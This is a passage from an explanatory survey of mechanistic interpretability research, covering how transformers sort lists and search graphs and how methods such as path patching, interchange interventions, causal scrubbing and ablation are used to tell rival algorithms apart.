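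In the trained models, the first-layer head mostly attends from the number just written to the next larger number in the list. A single layer is enough for this task, so Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer to see whether the models used it. Some models, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others, which they call two-stage, fell to about zero. The models differed only in their random initial weights. Removing the first attention layer reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

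The two kinds of model have similar attention patterns, but single-stage patterns are more spread out. On average, about 3.6 tokens get more than 4% of the weight in the first layer of a single-stage model, compared with about 1.5 in either layer of a two-stage model. This difference is visible when the two are compared side by side, but someone with only one of them would see a head that attends mainly to the next number and a little to larger ones, which fits selection sort well enough.

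A single-stage model can write the correct number even when its attention head puts the most weight on a wrong one. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the head only narrows the list to a few candidates, and the MLP layers and final output step then choose among them. If so, the attention pattern doesn't show the final choice, as in the bracket tally.

The split between the two kinds is probably less sharp than it looks, because a list counts as correct only if every number is right. A model that got each of 16 numbers right 80% of the time, independently, would sort only about 3% of lists correctly. In a separate set of 40 models, Gatmiry and colleagues counted 15 as two-stage when they required near-zero accuracy on whole lists, and 17 when they required less than 90% accuracy on single numbers, so a few models seem to fall in between.

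### Why longer lists are harder

Gatmiry and colleagues then tested the models on longer lists, up to one containing every number in the vocabulary. Two-stage models sorted them almost perfectly, but single-stage models did not. The explanation they propose depends on the gap between a number and the next larger one in the list. If a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the mean gap is

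$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

For any number in the list below $N$, the chance that the list also contains the number directly above it is $(K-1)/(N-1)$. With $N = 256$, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Chance that the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Longer lists are therefore more crowded. To separate length from crowding, one can use a short list of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order. Two-stage models sorted such lists but single-stage models failed, so crowding alone is enough to make single-stage models fail.

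Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers still got 89% of the individual numbers right when all 32 were consecutive. But if the errors were independent, only about 3% of those lists would be entirely correct. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, whose training lists contained many more small gaps, made no errors on fully consecutive lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare in training, which is true of long runs of small gaps, but a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 256 contains almost one gap of 1 on average. Single-stage models sort ordinary lists perfectly, so they must handle these isolated gaps. They seem to fail when many candidates are close together just above the current number. The attention patterns fit this explanation. At eight times the training length, the first layer of single-stage models gave an average of 8.7 tokens more than 4% of the attention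 weight each, compared with 3.1 tokens in two-stage models.

### Small gaps and large gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues argue that in two-stage models, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second mainly handles large ones. As the gap grows, the first-layer head attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers the model has already written, none of which can be the answer. With the second attention layer removed, most two-stage models still predicted the next number perfectly when the gap was 1. The rest did not, so even models of the same kind divide the work between layers differently.

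The strongest evidence comes from forcing a head to attend to a wrong number and checking whether the model then writes that number. Gatmiry and colleagues did this in 23 two-stage models with lists of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one version, they changed what the first-layer head attended to but kept the second attention layer's input the same, so the change could affect the output only through routes that bypass that layer. In the other, they changed what the second-layer head attended to.

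Forcing the second-layer head worked nearly 100% of the time on average, whatever the gap. Forcing the first-layer head worked in some cases when the gap was 1, much less often at a gap of 10, and almost never at 20. At a gap of 1, either intervention alone worked on the same input in about 20% of cases, though this share varied widely between models. So the first layer's attention can decide the output when the next number is close, but it has almost no direct effect when that number is far away.

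Accuracy depends on the size of the current number as well as the gap. In one analysis without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was close to chance for small current numbers and close to perfect for those above about 250. At a gap of 10, accuracy levelled off at about 70% even for large numbers.

These experiments show that the layers have different effects at different gaps. This difference between the layers may be what lets two-stage models sort long lists, but the evidence for that is mainly correlational. For example, among two-stage models trained on lists of only four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 were also more accurate on lists of 256 numbers ($r = 0.77$).

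### An upper bound from the first layer

At average gaps, the second-layer head of a two-stage model attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first-layer head. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the first layer provides a hint. For example, if the current number is 250 and the first-layer head attends to 280, the second-layer head could use 280 as an upper bound and search only between 250 and 280, which is easier than ranking the whole list.

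To examine this, they wrote the second layer's attention score as

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x)\cdot k(t, y)$$

where $z$ is the current number, $t$ is the number that might receive attention, and $x$ and $y$ are the numbers to which the first-layer head attends from $z$ and $t$. Changing $y$ made almost no difference, but changing $x$ did, with high scores for numbers between $z$ and $x$. The first layer therefore affects the second layer's query and hardly affects its keys.

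They also set the current number to 250 and forced the first-layer head to attend to various larger numbers. The second-layer head's top choice usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and it rose with the forced number before levelling off at about 300. A head that found the smallest number above 250 in the whole list would have the same attention pattern on ordinary inputs, but forcing the first-layer head's attention wouldn't change its choice.

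The experiment shows that the second layer's attention depends on the hint, but not that the hint makes sorting more accurate. The relationship also did not hold when the forced number was very close to 250, as it usually is in very long lists, so Gatmiry and colleagues propose the hint as an explanation only for intermediate lengths. A direct test of the hint's effect on accuracy would be to give the second layer a misleadingly high bound and measure how many more errors the model makes.

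### Choosing the solution in advance

Small changes to the size of the initial weights can determine which kind of sorting model training produces. When the weights of both layers started with a standard deviation of 0.01, 26% of models became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013 made all models two-stage, while raising only the first layer's to 0.012 produced no two-stage models. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and so develops useful structure first, but they don't test this.

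Task difficulty matters too. Nearly all models with a vocabulary of 64 numbers were single-stage, while most with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage. Wider models were more often single-stage.

The two-stage solution isn't better in general. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest number in a list that could contain duplicates, and here single-stage models did better on long lists. Two-stage models struggled when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer. They were better with duplicates, perhaps because duplicates require sharper attention. If the minimum has a score of $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

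$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

For ten copies, the difference must exceed 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why a second layer might help.

Even for sorting, the link between the two kinds of model and performance on long lists depends on the architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model in the main comparison was single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists. One-layer models with two heads also sorted long lists. Sorting in one stage therefore doesn't by itself make a model fail on long lists.

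### Looking for a route in Llama

The evidence on route finding in large language models is thinner than the evidence from Gatmiry and colleagues, who could train hundreds of small models and intervene on them. *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The prompt describes a hotel where the lobby connects to rooms O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M. The model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether someone can get from the lobby to W.

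Eberle and colleagues considered two standard search algorithms. Breadth-first search visits all rooms one step away, then all rooms two steps away, so it might go O, G, W, Q, V, M. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, so it might go O, W, Q, G, V, M. If each layer of the model carried out one step, researchers might be able to read the order of the visits from the layers.

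In the smaller model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and significantly more to rooms on the wrong path in three. Over all layers, the difference was 0.33 on a log-odds scale, or about 39% more attention when the weights are small. Attention to W peaked in layers 13 and 14. The larger model had similar patterns, with a clearer separation between the correct and wrong paths.

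These statistics probably don't show how common the pattern is across graphs. The single-layer tests have 31 degrees of freedom and the model has 32 heads per layer, which suggests that each test compared the heads on a single prompt. Every room in the prompt was reachable from the lobby, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been right every time.

Eberle and colleagues looked for the order of search in the model's internal vectors instead of its attention. In each layer, they found the two rooms with the most similar vectors and treated that pair as the layer's step. They compared the sequence of pairs with every possible run of each algorithm. On average, 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps didn't have to be in neighbouring layers. From layer 4 onwards, the vectors also changed smoothly, with no sign of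 separate steps.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't neatly match classical search algorithms, and suggest that it gradually directs attention towards the right path. The low scores are evidence against a search that takes one step per layer and makes the two rooms in each step the most similar pair. They are much weaker evidence against search in general, because a model could explore many connections in the same layer or represent its progress differently.

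### Other explanations for the correct path

Attention to the correct path also has simpler explanations. In the hotel prompt, at least three rules would favour O and W:

| Rule | Why it favours O and W | A prompt that would test it | What the rule predicts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal matching | "W" in the question matches "W" in the description, and O is nearby in the text | A longer route from the lobby through O and P to W, with each connection in a separate, shuffled sentence | Weight on W and P, but not on O |
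| Backward chaining | It goes from W to O and then to the lobby | An extra room K that leads to W but can't be reached from the lobby | Weight on K as well as O |
| Prompt order | The description mentions O's branch first | The same hotel with G's branch first | Weight on G's branch |

Backward chaining can find a route, but it starts from the goal, while the searches that Eberle and colleagues tested start from the lobby. A search from the lobby would never reach K but might visit G, which backward chaining has no reason to visit. Eberle and colleagues showed attention patterns for all four possible goals, which gives some evidence about prompt order, but they kept the order of the connections fixed.

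The hotel is a tree, a graph with only one route between any two places. This makes the candidate algorithms especially hard to tell apart, because any algorithm that finds the right route ends up with the same rooms. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes a related criticism of theoretical work on trees, where there is little need for genuine search. New prompts could show which algorithm best predicts the model's attention, but an intervention would still be needed to find out whether the model uses the rooms it attends to.

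### Backward chaining in a small transformer

In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) intervened in this way on a model they had trained from scratch. The model was a six-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on trees with 16 nodes. It received a shuffled list of edges (connections), a goal and the root of the tree, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

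Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the model used backward chaining:

1. For each edge from A to B, the first layer copies A's identity to B's position.
2. The model also copies the goal to the last position.
3. If the goal is B, a head in the next layer attends to B in the edge list and copies A from there.
4. The next layer looks for A in the same way and copies its parent, and so on up the tree.

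The heads in the last two steps are called deduction heads. In step 3, a deduction head attends to another copy of the goal, exactly as a goal-matching head would, but it passes on the goal's parent. The attention pattern at that step therefore can't distinguish backward chaining from goal matching.

To tell the two apart, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should write the node two edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output from another tree that had the same node in that position. If the head had been passing on the goal itself, a replacement from a tree with a different goal would have disrupted the answer. With these replacements, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges,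 the longest that five deduction heads can climb.

For longer paths, the model also climbed from other nodes in parallel and stored the partial paths at positions it didn't otherwise use, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these positions with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

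The model also has a fallback for when it can't reach the current node by climbing. In the last two layers, the heads attend to every edge except those leading from the current node to its children. Attending to an edge lowers the logit of the node it leads to and raises the logit of the node it comes from. Suppose the current node R leads to A and B, and A leads to C and D. The heads attend to the edges from A to C and D, which lowers C and D, raises A, and leaves B unchanged, so A gets the highest score. The rule favours children that have children of their own, although the heads don't attend to the edges from R to those children.

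Trees suit backward chaining because each node has only one parent, so the model never has to choose between paths as it moves from the goal to the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a theoretical construction in which a one-layer transformer writes out the goal-to-root path one step at a time, but uses two stages for the root-to-goal path.

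The evidence on prompt order is less complete. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only those that ran from the leaves to the root. Their preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders, with some differences in where the model stored partial paths.

### Searching from every node at once

In graphs where nodes can have several parents, going backwards from the goal no longer determines the route. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles to choose the next node on a path to the goal. Ordinary random graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. They therefore designed a balanced set of graphs with a wide range of search distances and no useful shortcuts,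 and models trained on these graphs were nearly perfect.

To work out how, they changed one attention weight at a time, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row, and noted which changes reduced the logit of the model's answer. For each important weight, they changed parts of the input to see which tokens and positions the query and key depended on. They then traced how information moved from the input to the answer.

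In the resulting account, the model searches from every node in parallel. Each node stores the set of nodes it can reach. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, an attention head copies node 3's set to node 1, so node 1's set now includes node 5. Because every node does this in every layer, the sets can double in size with each layer, much as the blocks of actions doubled in the associative algorithm for rearrangements. The search can also run backwards, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

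Saparov and colleagues found this mechanism in almost all examples from the trained models, but not in an untrained model. This comparison is important because a method that looks for chains of useful attention might find them in any model. However, the method discards attention that doesn't fit the proposed mechanism, and Saparov and colleagues accept that the trained models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

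The experiments raised attention weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the low weight on that token carried the information. Like the fallback heads in Brinkmann and colleagues' model, these heads could mislead someone who looked only at where the attention was strongest.

A model that searched this way would probably match neither breadth-first nor depth-first search in the comparison by Eberle and colleagues. It explores from all the nodes at once, so no single pair of rooms would correspond to each layer's step.

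### Attention to the goal without step-by-step search

Heads may also attend to the goal because the model estimates distance. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to 10 nodes. Some second-layer heads attended to edges containing the current node, and others to edges containing the goal. One could easily mistake this pattern for a search from both ends.

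Cohen and colleagues found that the model's vectors for edges after the first layer were correlated with coordinates from a spectral decomposition, a method that places closely connected edges near each other. They found no evidence of traditional shortest-path algorithms, and propose that the model instead chooses the next edge by its distance from the goal in these coordinates. An algorithm they wrote on this principle was right 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the model.

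The similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two work alike, since any good shortest-path algorithm would also be right nearly every time. A more informative test would be to check whether both fail on the same graphs, or to move an edge's vector in the model and see whether the chosen path changes as predicted.

Models trained on the same simple route-finding task may learn different mechanisms. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three 12-layer transformers to follow chains of three links. In all three, the first relevant head connected the two tokens in each pair, but the later heads were arranged very differently. Muşat worked out the mechanisms from the attention patterns and checked them with ablations.

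The training data can also favour a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell whether two nodes are connected if the graph's diameter (the longest of its shortest paths) is at most $3^L$, which is 9 for two layers. Training graphs within this limit led the model towards a correct algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters led it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. In experiments, keeping the training graphs within the limit made standard transformers learn the correct algorithm too.

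### Interventions in language models

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gave a language model prompts showing transitions between the nodes of a graph, from which the model had to predict a plausible next node. The experiment copied the residual stream vector at the last token from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one. Doing this in late layers made the model favour neighbours from the clean graph, including neighbours whose connection to the current node never appeared in the corrupted prompt.

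Copying the vector had a positive effect even on connections missing from the corrupted prompt, so the model can't just have been repeating transitions from that prompt. But the clean prompt may have contained those connections, in which case the copied vector could have carried the answer. The effect appeared only late, turning positive by layer 26, as one would expect if the vector held an almost finished prediction. Showing that the model had worked out the graph's structure would require testing connections missing from both prompts.

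In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the hotel study, take a different approach to some of the questions it raised. They had language models solve problems in writing, including graph navigation, and grouped the internal vectors the models produced as they worked. From these groups they derived vectors for operations such as finding the nearest neighbour. Adding one of these vectors to the residual stream made the model carry out that operation more often in its written reasoning.

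This is causal evidence that the vectors can influence how a model solves a problem. It doesn't settle what happened in the hotel study, where Llama had to answer in one word and any search had to take place inside the network. Lippl and colleagues also focused mainly on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. For the hotel prompt, one could copy the vectors at O from a prompt in which O leads to different rooms, then check whether the answer changes. The test would need some unreachable goals, so that "yes" isn't always correct.

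## Experiments that separate rival algorithms

In the sorting and graph-search studies, the most useful experiments changed something inside a model in a way that made rival algorithms predict different results. One can plan such an experiment in five steps:

1. Write each rival as a causal graph: a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. Find a variable on which the rivals differ.
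3. Choose inputs or interventions for which the rivals predict different results.
4. Decide on a measure and a baseline before seeing the results.
5. Put every rival through the same test.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a mathematical basis for this approach. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A researcher can intervene on either by fixing a variable's value and letting the other variables follow their usual rules. The algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network if corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Matching the network's outputs on ordinary inputs isn't enough, since the rival algorithms may all do so.

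The rival algorithm has to be tested as well as the favoured one, because a score of 90% supports the favoured algorithm over the rival only if the rival would have scored lower.

### Swapping information in an induction head

Take the string A B C D A, and suppose that a head puts most of its weight on B from the last A. As described earlier, the head could be matching the current token to a previous-token record in B's key, attending a fixed distance back, or using pointer arithmetic on a copy of the first A's position. Other strings could separate some of these accounts, but an intervention can test the mechanism directly. Only the matching account makes attention depend on the previous-token records in the keys, so the researcher can swap two of them:

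1. Run the model and save what the previous-token head wrote at B ("after A") and at D ("after C").
2. Run the model again. When it computes the induction head's keys, subtract the record at each of these positions and add the other one. Leave the queries, the values and all other heads unchanged.
3. Compare the weights on B and D with those in the original run.

Another intervention tests pointer arithmetic. In the induction head's query at the last A, the researcher replaces the copied position, 1, with 3. The accounts predict that most of the weight will be on these tokens:

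| Account | No intervention | Records swapped in the keys | Position changed in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | B | D | B |
| Fixed distance | B | B | B |
| Pointer arithmetic | B | B | D |

A head can also combine mechanisms. Suppose one head adds 6 to a token's score for a match, while another adds 3 for a match and 3 for the right distance. Both give B about 99% of the weight at first. After the key swap, the matching head gives D 99%, and the mixed head gives B and D about 47% each. Recording the size of the shift is therefore better than recording only which token gets the most weight.

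A separate experiment tests whether the head copies the token it attends to. The researcher freezes the head's attention weights, so that most of the weight stays on B's position, and swaps the value vectors at B and D. A copying head should now raise D's logit instead of B's, and a suppressing head should lower D's logit. Measuring only the head's direct contribution to the logits excludes the effects of later layers. If neither logit changes much, the head may be passing on something else, such as a position, and its effect would show up in later heads.

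If the weight stays on B after the key swap, the matching account could still be right, because other heads may also have recorded the previous token. A useful follow-up is to swap the outputs of all the earlier heads at the two positions. Swapping the complete key vectors would only check that the intervention works, because their scores would trade places under all three accounts.

### Freezing and forcing attention

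In their frozen-pattern ablations, Olsson and colleagues remove a head but reuse the attention weights from a run of the intact model. Removing the head can then change the information that later heads move but not the positions they attend to, whereas an ordinary ablation can change both.

Comparing an ordinary ablation with one that freezes attention patterns gives a rough idea of how a head affects the output. An ideal previous-token head works by changing where the induction head attends, so the ordinary ablation should do a lot of damage and the frozen one very little. A researcher who ran only the frozen version could wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), the two versions had similar results, which suggests that the heads in that study didn't affect the output mainly by redirecting later heads.

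Freezing a head's attention pattern can't show why the head attends to a token, because the experiment supplies the pattern instead of letting the head compute it. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses a more drastic version with the same limitation. It gives selected heads one fixed pattern for all inputs and removes their queries and keys, though their outputs still depend on the input through the values. Training resumes after the change, so the rest of the model can adapt. Good performance would show that a model can learn to do without input-dependent attention in those heads, but the original model may still have relied on it.

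Forcing replaces a head's attention pattern with one the researcher chooses. Researchers can impose the pattern that a hypothesised rule predicts and measure how much performance survives. Scherlis's idealised matching rule, described at the start, recovered only about 65% of an induction head's effect, but forcing a previous-token head to attend exactly one position back recovered 99%, so the simple description of that head was nearly complete. However, two rules that give the same weights on the test texts get the same score, so this test can't show which one the head follows.

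Researchers can also force a head to attend to a wrong token and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Gatmiry and colleagues did with sorting models. They held the second layer's input fixed to isolate the first layer's direct effect. This shows whether the model uses what the head retrieves, but again not how the head normally selects it.

### Path patching

Path patching, the method that identified GPT-2's name movers, works because the input to each component is the sum of the token vector and everything that earlier components wrote. To test a single connection from a sender to a receiver, one can proceed as follows, in line with the description in *Observable Propagation* (2023):

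1. Run the model on the original text and on a comparison text, and save the sender's outputs, $o$ and $o'$.
2. Run the original text again, but change the receiver's input from $x$ to $x - o + o'$. All other components still get the sender's original output.
3. Measure how much the model's final output changes.

Path patching can use just the query, key or value input of a head as the receiver, so it can separate effects on where the head attends from effects on what it passes on. The choice of comparison text affects how easily a change in the output can be attributed, so *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers.

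Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output is

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own input makes the paths independent:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

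To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, one sets $x_3$ to the comparison text and the other three to the original. If the claim is right, the model's output stays the same.

Real claims are rarely exactly right, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compute the share of the effect that a hypothesis explains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unimportant paths get the comparison text}}{\text{average change when all the paths get it}}$$

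They applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads, counting only paths through the induction heads. The change was the absolute difference in loss on each token of ordinary web text. They tested the standard account in three parts, then added the paths from all the other first-layer heads at the same positions:

| Input to the induction heads | Standard account | With other first-layer heads |
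|---|---|---|
| Values, from the attended token | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries, from the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys, from the token before the attended one | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The added heads often attend to their own position, so their outputs contain a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads had apparently also learned to read this copy. The keys hardly improved, which suggested that they also depended on earlier tokens. Letting queries and keys use the three most recent tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

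To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model did better or worse than the original. One text mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and, soon afterwards, the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction, so it was better at predicting "Jazz". But it was also worse at predicting repeated words like "Newport" itself.

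They concluded that one of the heads also follows a simpler rule, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that tend to be repeated, whatever the current token is, and copies them. They estimated that the hypothesis at that stage explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on tokens that repeat for any reason. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the overall share to 73.5%. They found this rival to induction because the test score was too low.

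A high score would have been weaker evidence, because this measure tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three fully explain the behaviour, so all ten sets of three would get a perfect score. Path patching also identifies only which paths matter, so two algorithms that send different information along the same paths can both pass.

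### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests what a component represents. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces one internal activation with its value from a source input. The researcher then makes the same swap for the corresponding variable in the proposed algorithm and compares the two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One algorithm first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, while its rival first computes $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$. They agree on every ordinary input. Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 7. The researcher copies one activation from the source run into the base run:

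| If the activation represents | The network should answer |
|---|---|
| $S$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $T$ | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The final sum | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

With 4, 5, 6 as the source, both algorithms would predict 12, and the experiment couldn't distinguish them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, so researchers have to find the informative ones themselves.

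The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes a network that is always right on ordinary inputs but doesn't always give the predicted answer under these interventions, so it doesn't implement the proposed algorithm in the proposed places.

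This measure needs a baseline too. If the algorithm predicts a changed answer for only 30% of the pairs, an intervention with no effect still scores 70%. Reporting separate scores for pairs with and without a predicted change avoids this problem.

Failure is ambiguous, because each test combines a claim about the algorithm with a claim about where the network stores a variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong locations may miss causal structure that is present. One response is to search for the location. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, each variable corresponds to a subspace of a vector instead of a whole component. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the intervention replaces the base vector with

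$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Only the part of the vector inside the subspace changes. This can find variables that share neurons with others, but searching through many subspaces also makes it easier to find one that passes by chance. A fair comparison would give each rival algorithm an equally thorough search and test the subspaces it finds on new pairs.

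### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing applies many such replacements at once and so tests a whole hypothesis together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sets out the method, which works backwards from the output:

1. Match each variable in the hypothesised algorithm to a part of the network.
2. For each part that has a variable, take its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
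3. For each part that has none, take its activation from any random input.
4. Do the same for the inputs to each part that has a variable, and continue back to the text.
5. Compare the performance of the scrubbed network with that of the original.

Suppose a network must output whether at least one of its first two input numbers is greater than 3, and we hypothesize that one component computes whether the first number is greater than 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace this component's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If the component instead encodes the first number's exact value, and the network uses that value, performance will fall.

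Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0, a value it never outputs. Later layers may respond oddly to 0, even if they don't use the difference between 1 and −1. An activation from a randomly chosen input is always one the component really produces, and substituting it removes only the connection to the current input.

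*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* seems to use the same two-layer model as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from random texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, an increase of 0.053. Measured as shares of that increase, the three parts of the standard account scored 90% for values, 51% for queries and 79% for keys, and the full account scored 35%.

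All four figures are higher than those from path patching. One likely reason is that the scrubbing experiment compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a hypothesis raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average loss doesn't change, but the average absolute difference is 0.5. The scrubbing experiment also used only contexts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. Comparing 79% from one study with 53% from another may therefore be of little use in judging which explanation is better.

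Later refinements raised the score, partly by making the hypothesis less specific. Allowing for the other first-layer heads and for the three most recent tokens raised it to 76%. It rose to 91% when the researchers stopped scrubbing the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, but the hypothesis then no longer claimed anything about how those heads work. Treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current token made the hypothesis more specific and lowered the score to 86%. Scrubbing makes fewer replacements when a hypothesis makes fewer claims, so a fair comparison needs rival hypotheses that are about equally specific.

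Redwood Research also scrubbed a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or not. The proposed explanation was that some heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while another head checks that the depth never becomes negative. The full explanation recovered 72% of performance, but this figure makes the result look better than it was, because the baseline was the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is very high for such a confident model. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and always predicting that probability would give a lower loss of 0.573. The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful, because correcting the scrubbed model's overconfidence would probably improve its loss a lot.

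Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the dataset, since they allow the same replacements. It can also accept an incomplete explanation. If a researcher's explanation leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit, like GPT-2's negative name movers, scrubbing those heads improves performance and can offset errors elsewhere in the explanation.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was to produce negative results, which led his team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. A reply to his review pointed out that the method has confirmed explanations of several small models, including some that do modular arithmetic. The disagreement is mostly about whether large models have explanations simple enough to test. When comparing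 two rival algorithms, a low score for both is still useful because it is a reason not to choose the less bad one.

### Compensation after ablation

*The Hydra Effect* found that when one attention layer of a language model is removed, another layer can compensate, even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training, which might be expected to encourage backups). It also found that late MLP layers suppress the model's most likely token. If an earlier layer stops promoting that token, these MLP layers may suppress it less, which would look like compensation even though no component had taken over the removed layer's job.

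A component can be important in the intact model yet seem unnecessary after ablation, because later layers can compensate for its removal. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the right answer's logit, and later layers respond to its removal by adding 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, which is the head's total effect. Removing the head while holding the later layers' outputs at their original values gives its direct effect of 2. The difference between the two effects, 1.5, is the amount of compensation.

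Removing several heads together can reveal shared work. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested four candidate heads among the 16 in a model's first layer:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy on the target task | General language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| One candidate at a time | 0.596 to 0.831 | 1.712 to 1.740 |
| All four candidates | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four control heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
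| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by a total of 0.366, but removing them together lowers it by 0.692. Removing the control heads damages general performance nearly as much but doesn't harm the task, so the large drop is not just the result of damaging the model. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't respond to one another's removal. More likely, their outputs overlap, or later layers can function with any three of them.

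Kadem and Zheng note that common criteria for faithful explanations assume that components act independently. When heads have backups, the importance of one head depends on which others are present, so a null result from ablating one head is weak evidence against an algorithm that uses it. The comparison is fairer if the researcher includes the possible backup in each rival algorithm's graph, then ablates it too.

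### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also change behaviour because it puts the model into an unusual state. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* set the attention weights of induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero. Zeroing one head made little difference, but with more than three zeroed, the model could no longer detect the target patterns. The study took this as evidence that a few heads do most of the pattern recognition, but it also found broken outputs. Each row of attention weights normally sums to 1, so a row of zeros never occurs in an intact model, and some of the damage may have come from this rather than from the loss of induction.

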